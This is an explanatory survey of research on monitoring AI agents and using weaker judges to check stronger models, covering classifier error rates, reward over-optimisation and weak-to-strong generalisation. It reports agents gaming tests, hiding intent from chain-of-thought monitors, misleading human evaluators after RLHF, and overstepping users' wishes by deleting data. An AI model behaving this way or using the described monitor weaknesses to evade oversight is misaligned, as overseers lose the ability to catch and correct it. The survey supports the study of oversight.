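In a 2025 study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produces reasoning models, had not made chains of thought much less informative. The finding came from two training runs, and OpenAI warned that it might not hold at a larger scale. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease" in how informative Astra's chain of thought was to a monitor. Astra was also harder to monitor at most output lengths when the monitor had the full context, so longer outputs did not solve the problem.

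This makes another of the company's results difficult to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but the monitor may also have missed more of its misbehaviour. As a hypothetical example, suppose that two agents each misbehave in 100 runs, and that the monitor misses 20% of the older agent's misbehaviour and 60% of the newer one's. Ignoring false alarms, the older agent gets 80 flags and the newer one 40, although they misbehaved equally often. A fall in flags is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour when the agent has also become harder to monitor.

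### Monitors tested on paired examples

Yang and colleagues measured both kinds of error directly with AutoMonitor-Bench, the benchmark mentioned in the first section. They collected 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one good and one bad response to the same task. The bad responses covered three types of misbehaviour. In the first, a model gave harmful answers or wrote insecure code. In the second, it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one because of a misleading hint, such as a user claiming to be sure of the wrong answer. In the third, it exploited a loophole in how the task would be scored, for instance by writing a note to influence an automated reviewer.

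The 22 monitors had miss rates from under 10% to about 70%. The table gives the miss rate and then the false alarm rate for four of them, whose only task was to classify whether a response contained misbehaviour.

| Monitor | Harmful or insecure | Swayed by a hint | Exploiting a loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
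| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

For three of the four monitors, responses that exploited a loophole were the hardest type to tell apart from honest work. The monitors missed these responses no more often than responses swayed by a hint, but they also flagged about half or more of the honest responses to the same tasks. Their balanced accuracy was therefore only 58% to 66% for loopholes, compared with 69% to 79% for hints.

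Asking a monitor to quote evidence made it flag more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%, so its balanced accuracy dropped from about 75% to 68%. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, while Qwen3-14B improved. The poor results may be partly due to the prompts, which did not define misbehaviour. In Xu's experiments, judges improved greatly once they knew what to check.

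AutoMonitor-Bench doesn't show how these rates change as agents become more capable. Most of the bad responses came from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were no more capable than many of the monitors, so the monitors often made these errors without having to judge a stronger model.

### Training on obvious misbehaviour

Developers can easily produce examples of insecure code, but they can't anticipate every loophole an agent might find. Yang and colleagues tested whether training a monitor on obvious misbehaviour would help it detect subtler kinds. The small model described in the first section learned to catch insecure code but missed most of the loopholes in programming tasks. Even after training on all the available data, it missed 70% of them, up from 49% before any training.

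They repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B. The table shows its miss rate and false alarm rate on loopholes, and the balanced accuracy calculated from them.

| Training | Loopholes in programming tasks | Loopholes in questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% / 47% / 55% | 37% / 13% / 75% |
| Insecure code | 90% / 1% / 55% | 56% / 0.2% / 72% |
| Answers swayed by a hint | 15% / 79% / 53% | 12% / 21% / 83% |

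Training on insecure code more than doubled the miss rate on programming tasks but left balanced accuracy unchanged. The model could barely recognise these loopholes before training, and the training only made it flag far fewer responses.

Training generally carried over poorly between tasks, as Yang and colleagues say, but training on answers swayed by a hint improved the detection of loopholes in questions, raising balanced accuracy from 75% to 83%. These two tasks may have had more in common than other pairs did, since many of the loopholes also depended on misleading hints in the prompt.

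### Long runs and unannounced decisions

Agents can also make consequential choices without intending to cheat. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models as monitors on finding such choices. One of its three tests used 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did, such as deleting saved data while tidying up. The monitor saw only the part of the session before the objection and had to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it.

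Reviewers had marked the passages that supported each correct answer. Seven of the eight models cited at least one of these passages in 48% to 55% of sessions, and the eighth did so in 34%. With only 100 sessions, differences of a few points between those seven could easily be due to chance.

Another test gave the monitors no statement of intent. The researchers made five changes to each of 100 software projects, so that the code no longer did what its documentation described but still passed its existing tests. One change, for example, made a program that should count only exact matches between answers also accept similar ones, which altered the meaning of the program's scores. The monitors scored from 0.17 to 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the code responsible. Two AI judges assigned these scores, one of which came from the same model family as one of the best-scoring monitors. The monitors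 in this test had to understand both the documentation and the code, whereas GPT-4o in the 2025 experiment could often rely on the agent's own description of its plan.

The evidence was also harder to find in longer sessions. On average, three of the models cited a marked passage in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. The longer sessions may also have been more difficult in other ways. The drop is compatible with OpenAI's finding that agents are easier to monitor when they reason for longer. Longer reasoning can add statements about what the agent is doing, while a longer session can hide the one decision that matters among many routine steps.

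Sun and colleagues improved the results by reorganising the material before the monitor read it. Their software, which doesn't use a language model, groups each request with the actions and responses that belong to it. In the longest third of sessions, this raised the average from 42% to 53%. The monitors were no more capable than before, so some of their misses must have come from how the evidence was arranged.

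### A monitor that ignores the agent's reasoning

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Actions such as reading files or editing them within the project go ahead without a check. To judge other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the output of its tools.

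Anthropic tested a monitor that checks Claude's actions in two stages. The first stage outputs yes or no immediately and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it gives a decision. The tests used 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' normal work, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

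| | False alarms in normal work | Misses, real cases | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the miss rate on real cases. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The miss rate was much lower on artificial leaks, so relying on artificial tests alone would understate how often real cases are missed.

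Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow a harmful action. When the company tried including the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. OpenAI found that its monitors did better when they could read the agent's reasoning. The results probably differ because the two companies were looking for different faults. An agent that knowingly cheats may write down its plan, whereas an overeager agent is trying to help, so its reasoning is more likely to justify the action than to admit a fault. Anthropic regards hiding the reasoning and monitoring it as complementary approaches.

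In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. To judge this case, the monitor has to understand what the command does and also work out what the user meant, which a vague request may not make clear.

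### Classifiers compared with people

Without auto mode, users approve or reject each action themselves, and they approve about 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one of the approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers missed 86.4% of these commands, while the classifier missed 11%. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

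The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Still, the experiment suggests that having a person approve every action would add little to the classifier. People blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with artificial examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic had used to make the changes. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

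An outside test of the earlier version had a much worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate and a 19.8% false alarm rate on 253 actions. The testers placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not allowed to change. The published rates imply that the system let 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions through without sending them to the classifier. Among the 91 that reached it, the miss rate was still about 70%. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with some human verification, so the labels are less certain than a fixed answer key. The test does not contradict the 17% figure, since it concentrated on borderline cases, but it shows how much a miss rate depends on the cases tested.

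### Long runs in live use

Even at a very low rate, false alarms add up over a long run. If each action independently has a 0.4% chance of causing a false alarm, a run of 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one. Anthropic therefore lets the agent continue after a block. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, and the system escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

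A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a problem that develops over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its own coding agents with a strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, at maximum reasoning effort. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the layered system the company had by October. Probes on the agent's internal activations form the first layer, and a model that reviews the agent's work forms the second. An investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow, and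 people handle the response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. When it released Astra, it extended similar monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools, which it said took significant computing power.

A monitor can only catch misconduct in the runs it reads. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring as of 21 July 2026. For example, a monitor that reads 90% of runs and misses 10% of the misconduct in them will miss 19% of all misconduct if misconduct is equally common in the unread runs, and more if it is more common there.

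## What happens when a model is trained on a weaker judge's verdicts

A monitor that only reads an agent's runs does not change the agent. But developers can also use a judge's verdicts to choose among a model's outputs, or as rewards in training. The judge's known error rates may then no longer apply, because they describe ordinary outputs, not ones selected because the judge rated them highly.

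In best-of-*n* sampling, the simplest kind of selection, the generator writes *n* answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose that 10% of a generator's answers are good, 89% are plainly bad, and 1% are bad but the judge scores them above everything else. Given a random good answer and a random bad one, this judge prefers the good one about 99% of the time. The table shows which kind of answer the system keeps.

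| Answers per prompt | Good | Plainly bad | Bad but overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 10 | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| 30 | 71% | 3% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | under 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 0% | over 99.9% |

Selection helps a great deal at first, and the chance of picking a good answer peaks when there are 23 to choose from. Beyond that, extra answers mostly increase the chance of hitting the rare flaw. With 1,000 answers, the system almost always picks a bad one, even though neither the judge nor the generator has changed.

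Random error alone would not cause this reversal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a judge whose score is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected quality of an output with score *s* is

*s* × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

If the judge's errors vary as much as true quality does, an output that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. In this case, a higher score still means higher expected quality. But quality falls when the judge's errors grow in unusual outputs. For example, if longer answers tended to be better in the judge's training data, selection may produce answers far longer than any in that data.

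### Two curves for over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in reward models, which are judges trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used the preferences of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those preferences, then optimised a generator against each small judge using either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning. The small judge's score kept rising, while the ground-truth score rose and then fell.

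Two formulas fitted the true score *R*, measured relative to the starting point:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* is the distance the generator has moved from its original behaviour, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce that benefit later. Each method has its own values of α and β.

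The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more gradually, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-*n*, *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the distance grows very slowly. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score would peak at about 148 answers and lose all its gains only at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can move much further because each step builds on the last. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* score formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held up to *n* = 60,000.

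Larger judges had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. A larger generator did not exploit the judge more: generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at nearly the same distance, and the judge overrated both by about the same amount. This is some evidence that a wider capability gap does not by itself make over-optimisation worse. But the experiment compared only two generator sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. The ground truth also came from another reward model, so the experiment could not reveal errors that it shared with the judge.

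Replacing the judge during training should help. If developers train a new judge for each of *k* equal rounds, and α and β stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term, β*d* ln *k*. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second curve also describes methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for one surface cue, answer length, did not prevent over-optimisation in that study and may have made it worse.

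### Training that misled people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training also misleads real people. The study used two models, each with 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

The rewards came from automatic substitutes for human approval. For questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest unit tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

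After the models were trained, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The ground truth came from readers without a time limit and from full sets of unit tests. The table compares each model before and after training.

| Training reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Change in approval |
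|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

After training, people approved more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The miss rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase in missed errors. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

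When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case such a program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

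These generators were small, and the evaluators had relevant experience. Training can therefore produce a generator that fools a judge who is short of time, even if the judge is not generally weaker than the generator. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more capable evaluators would have been harder to fool.

### Training against a monitor

Later experiments found a similar problem with stronger models and AI judges. Baker and colleagues had shown that GPT-4o could catch nearly all of an agent's cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. They then trained an agent to pass the tests without triggering that monitor. Early in training, it produced more genuine solutions than an agent trained without the monitor and cheated no more often. Later it still cheated less than the other agent, but it cheated often, and the monitor's miss rate approached 100%.

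A miss rate of 100% is not always a bad result. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs and the monitor misses 5 of them. If training removed only the 95 cheats the monitor caught, the miss rate would rise to 100%, but 5 cheats would still go undetected, the same number as before. In the actual experiment, undetected cheating increased because the agent kept cheating at a fairly high rate without revealing its intent.

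Using the monitor only as a filter worked better. An agent could try each task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating that the monitor accepted began to rise quickly for the agent trained against it but stayed low for the ordinary agent. By the middle of training, however, the ordinary agent often failed to produce a solution the monitor accepted in 32 attempts. The monitor read only the chain of thought, and Baker and colleagues say that a monitor with access to the agent's actions would have caught cheats this simple.

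Developers might put similar pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. To check whether OpenAI's tests would reveal this, Guan, Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded uninformative reasoning in two training runs, described in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The run that applied this pressure generally greatly reduced what monitors could detect. The other run targeted only three topics and caused a small drop on one of 13 evaluations. Guan and colleagues suspect that these topics rarely came up in training, so the result is weak evidence that narrow pressure is harmless.

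OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern about deploying these models.

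Training can put the same pressure on final answers. Guan and colleagues mention a few cases in OpenAI's most advanced training runs in which an agent's final response fooled the monitors with text that seemed designed to fool a reward model.

### Students that surpass their teachers

In all these experiments the judge scored the trained model's own outputs, so training could lead the model towards whatever the judge overrated. A weak judge can instead label a fixed set of examples for a stronger model to learn from. The stronger model has no influence over those labels. It may become more accurate than the judge, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation.

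Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the ceiling, the best score the student could be expected to reach. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

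PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but the size of the improvement varied widely. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the gap was small, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. On reward modelling, the task closest to judging a chatbot's answers, they usually recovered about 10%.

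Burns and colleagues improved the language results by also training the student to be confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Training models of intermediate size in turn, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess but not on reward modelling.

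### Which errors a student copies

A student can surpass its teacher if it already represents the right concept and the teacher's errors are hard to predict. Suppose a teacher mislabels 20% of examples at random. A student that applies the right concept matches 80% of the labels, and no other general rule matches more, so training tends to favor the right concept. But if the teacher marks every long answer as good and every short one as bad, the student can match all the labels by measuring length, and training rewards it for copying the mistake.

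Burns and colleagues found signs of both effects. Students copied some of their teachers' errors, but larger students copied fewer. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training examples. With unlimited examples, ordinary training should make the student a perfect copy of the teacher, which would give a PGR of 0. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise finds that an intermediate number of labels works best. It cites a large 2025 study in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

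Other theoretical work identifies further conditions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that the student's results depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses how weak labels can draw out knowledge from a model's earlier training, but it assumes that the model has this knowledge.

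Experiments with reinforcement learning also suggest that the student's existing abilities matter. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models with very few examples, with noisy rewards, or with rewards calculated without known correct answers. Some models kept improving, while others quickly reached high rewards by memorising. The models that improved were those whose written reasoning already supported their answers before this training. Llama-3.2-3B at first failed in all three settings, but succeeded in all three after further training on mathematical or similar material and on worked reasoning.

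### Wider gaps and newer methods

The evidence is mixed on how the size of the gap affects PGR. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, PGR rose as students became larger. On an image-recognition benchmark, however, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily as the gap widened.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026, first released in 2025) also found smaller gains when the gap between teacher and student was wider. Its students learned from answers that smaller models had written, not from verdicts. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. But a larger student could also make better use of a weak teacher, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to much larger gaps.

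Some students became worse after training. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on two instruction-following tests fell from 35.2 to 23.4 when it was trained on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. The score instead rose slightly, to 35.9, if the smaller model had first been trained on preference data. A version of Burns and colleagues' confidence method reached 25.3.

The study's own method raised the score to 52.7. It compares the small model before and after preference training and favours words that the training made more likely:

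log (probability after training) − log (probability before training)

The subtraction removes much of what the small model would have written anyway, including some of its general weaknesses. It leaves mostly the direction in which training changed the model.

Several methods from 2026 apply the same idea. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that learning from a weak model's labels keeps the student near the weak model's level. Its method instead transfers the difference between two versions of a small model, which improved students already better than the small model. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies such a difference to the student's own base model. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a verifier supplies the reward, and the weak teacher only strengthens updates that the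 verifier supports. This speeds up learning, but only on tasks with a verifier that developers can trust.

The highest PGR came from AI agents working as researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with 0.5 billion parameters teach one with 4 billion to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days.

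The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found ways to game the tests. For example, choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was often correct, let them score well without using the teacher. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so the 0.97 may partly come from selecting the best of many attempts.

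### A good student does not make the teacher reliable

PGR measures a student's average performance, and researchers need ground truth to calculate it. It doesn't measure whether the teacher can recognise a particular good or bad output. Suppose the teacher is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student on 84, with a ceiling of 90. The PGR is 0.8. If the two disagree on 40 questions, the student is right on 32 of them and the teacher on 8, but nobody can tell which 8 without ground truth. Both also give the same wrong answer on another 8 questions.

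Success with today's models may also overstate what will be possible with models that surpass people. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models had already been trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, which may have made the right concepts easy to draw out. Human errors may also be easier for future models to imitate than small models' errors are for today's student models.

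Burns and colleagues measured how accurate the student was as a reward model but did not use it to train another model. Such training would select for outputs that the student scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

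## Ways to extend a weaker judge's reach

A developer who has only a weak judge can still change what it has to decide. The judge can compare two outputs instead of scoring one, pass doubtful cases to a stronger check, vote with other judges, receive objections from a stronger model, or use the generator's internal activations instead of its text.

### Comparing instead of scoring

Choosing the better of two essays demands less of a rater than scoring each out of ten, because the rater doesn't need a stable idea of what each score means, and any leniency cancels out by applying to both essays. Education researchers call this comparative judgement. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock (2014) had first-year mathematics students compare pairs of their classmates' answers to a calculus test without marking criteria. A statistical model much like the Elo system then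 turned their choices into a scale. Two randomly chosen groups of students produced similar results, which also agreed well with experts' judgements. The students had sat the same test themselves, so the study did not test weak judges on much stronger work.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested comparison across a real capability gap by having leading models from one half-year judge models released in the next. The judges saw only correct answers to questions the best older models could already solve, and the researchers used the verdicts to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions. In pairwise judging, the judge read one answer from an older model and one from a newer model and picked the one it thought came from the more capable model. In absolute scoring, it rated each answer alone from 1 to 10.

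To turn pairwise verdicts into a prediction, the researchers first had the judge compare older models whose capability they had already measured. This showed how strongly its preferences respond to real differences. If one unit of capability raises the log odds of winning a comparison by *k*, a newer model's estimated capability is

capability of the older model + (log odds of beating it) / *k*

Suppose *k* is 1.5 and a newer model wins 75 of 100 comparisons with an older model rated 1.0. The log odds are ln(75/25), or about 1.1, so the newer model's estimated rating is about 1.7. The final prediction is a weighted average of many such estimates.

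Over 16 newer models, the average squared error was 0.26 for pairwise judging and 1.01 for absolute scoring. A baseline that assigned every newer model the average capability of the older ones had an error of 1.37. Leniency cannot explain the gap between the two methods, because the researchers also calibrated the absolute scores on older models, which removes any constant offset.

Pairwise judging had many more verdicts to average, because it compared each newer model with seven or eight older ones. It cost $55 to $105 per half-year of models, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring. But with a tenth of the comparisons, at a cost of about $6, it still beat the simple average in coding and cybersecurity.

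On one physics question, direct comparison revealed a preference that separate scores did not. The small model gpt-oss-20b recalled a standard result, while the stronger GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge gave both answers 6 out of 10 but preferred GLM-5.2's when comparing them directly, whichever came first. None of its four verdicts mentioned GLM-5.2's slip in stating that the squares of +1 and −1 add up to 1. The judge had rewarded GLM-5.2 for including a derivation without checking it. Pairwise judging can therefore rank models by capability while missing the errors that a verifier or monitor has to catch.

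The predictions did not get worse as newer models moved further ahead of the strongest older one, but they failed when models began to work differently. Judges from late 2024 badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for other models released in the same half-year. Predictions were also poor when the judges and reference models were old. In science, the error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with judges and reference models from the previous half-year, but 10.39 with those from 2023. Pairwise judging was significantly better than the simple average in coding and cybersecurity, but not in mathematics or science.

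Different judges can rank models in the same order even when they give them different scores. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models describe images. A judge that could not see the image used each description to answer dozens of multiple-choice questions about the image. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three judges answered correctly using descriptions by the three best models.

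| Model that wrote the descriptions | Qwen3-32B as judge | Qwen3-8B as judge | Llama-3.1-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 43.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1 | 38.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.9 | 38.1 | 73.1 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the different scores mainly to how readily each judge answered that the description lacked the information. A judge that guesses instead will sometimes be right by luck. The ranking was the same each time, but this is limited evidence with only three models, and it doesn't prove that the ranking is valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write the questions, so they may favour the details it tends to mention. Changing the judge would not remove any such bias.

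Comparing two outputs also doesn't show whether either is acceptable, because one can be better than the other even when both are harmful. A guardrail classifier needs a fixed standard. Developers could supply one by comparing each new output with examples just above and just below the threshold for acceptability, much as essay raters use benchmark essays.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger check

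Like the cascades described earlier, escalation sends a weak judge's doubtful cases to a stronger check, such as a person or a better model. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for choosing which cases to send. The weak judge gives each answer a score *w* between 0 and 1. The rule assumes these scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct.

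Let a strong check cost 1 unit, accepting a wrong answer cost *a*, and rejecting a correct one cost *b*. The expected costs for an answer with score *w* are

- accept: *a*(1 − *w*)
- reject: *bw*
- use the strong check: 1

Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss gives two thresholds. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 5, the system should reject answers that score below 1/5, or 0.2, accept those above 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, and send the rest to the strong check. An answer that scores 0.9 goes to the strong check because accepting it would mean an expected loss of 2 units.

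Calibration alone does not make a judge useful. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but the rule in this example would send every answer to the strong check. The rule saves money only if many scores are close to 0 or 1.

As in any cascade, the weak judge's confident mistakes never reach the strong check. Suppose a new generator makes more convincing errors, and only 85% of the answers that score above 0.95 are now correct. Accepting one of these answers now has an expected loss of 3 units, compared with 1 unit for a strong check, but the rule still accepts it and nobody notices the change.

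Kiyani and colleagues therefore also send a small random share of confident verdicts to the strong check. Their algorithm raises the acceptance threshold when the strong check finds a wrong answer that scored above it, and lowers it slightly when it finds one that scored below. These adjustments balance when the miss rate reaches a preset target. A wrong answer found by a rare spot check moves the threshold further, to make up for similar answers that nobody checked.

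Kiyani and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error rates that holds even if the weak judge is badly calibrated or the kind of question changes, but this limit can be loose. With 10,000 wrong answers, spot checks on 5% of confident verdicts and a step size of 0.05 for the adjustments, the limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is about 14 percentage points above the target. The error rates in the experiments settled much closer to their targets, but a developer who needs a guarantee for rare harms would have to check far more cases.

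A model solved small Sudoku puzzles by proposing one digit at a time. It solved 44.2% of them with the strong check on every digit and 33.6% with the weak judge alone. With the two-threshold system, it solved 43.1% using 46% fewer strong checks. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak judge was less decisive, the two-threshold system used about 29% fewer strong checks (2 per problem against 2.8), and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

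The method treats the strong check as always correct, so it cannot detect errors that this check misses. It also controls only the average error rate. A new kind of attack that makes up 1% of all bad outputs could get through every time while raising the overall miss rate by at most one percentage point.

### Panels and the errors they share

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes and a single flag is enough to reject an output. Suppose each of three judges misses 30% of bad outputs. The table compares a case where their misses are independent with one where all three miss the same 20% of bad outputs and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest.

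| Rule for rejecting an output | Miss rate, independent judges | Miss rate, 20% invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| One judge flags it | 30% | 30% |
| At least two of three flag it | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| Any of the three flags it | 2.7% | 20.2% |

Acting on any flag rejects more good outputs. If each judge independently flags 5% of good outputs, a panel of three that acts on any flag rejects 14.3% of them, while a majority vote rejects only 0.7%. If the judges share blind spots, these extra rejections bring a much smaller reduction in misses, and as in Gutiérrez's formula, adding similar judges cannot bring the miss rate below 20%.

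The average correlation between pairs of judges does not determine how many bad outputs they all miss. Suppose three judges each miss half of the bad outputs. In the first case, all three miss the same quarter, and each judge alone misses a different quarter of the rest. In the second case, all three catch the same quarter, and each pair of judges misses a different quarter that the third judge catches. The correlation between any two judges is zero in both cases, but 25% of bad outputs get past all three judges in the first case and none do in the second.

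Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often models all fail on the same problem. All 67 models, from 21 providers, gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. No vote or cascade that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those 17 problems. The count is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that checks work by solving the problem itself may fail on the same problems.

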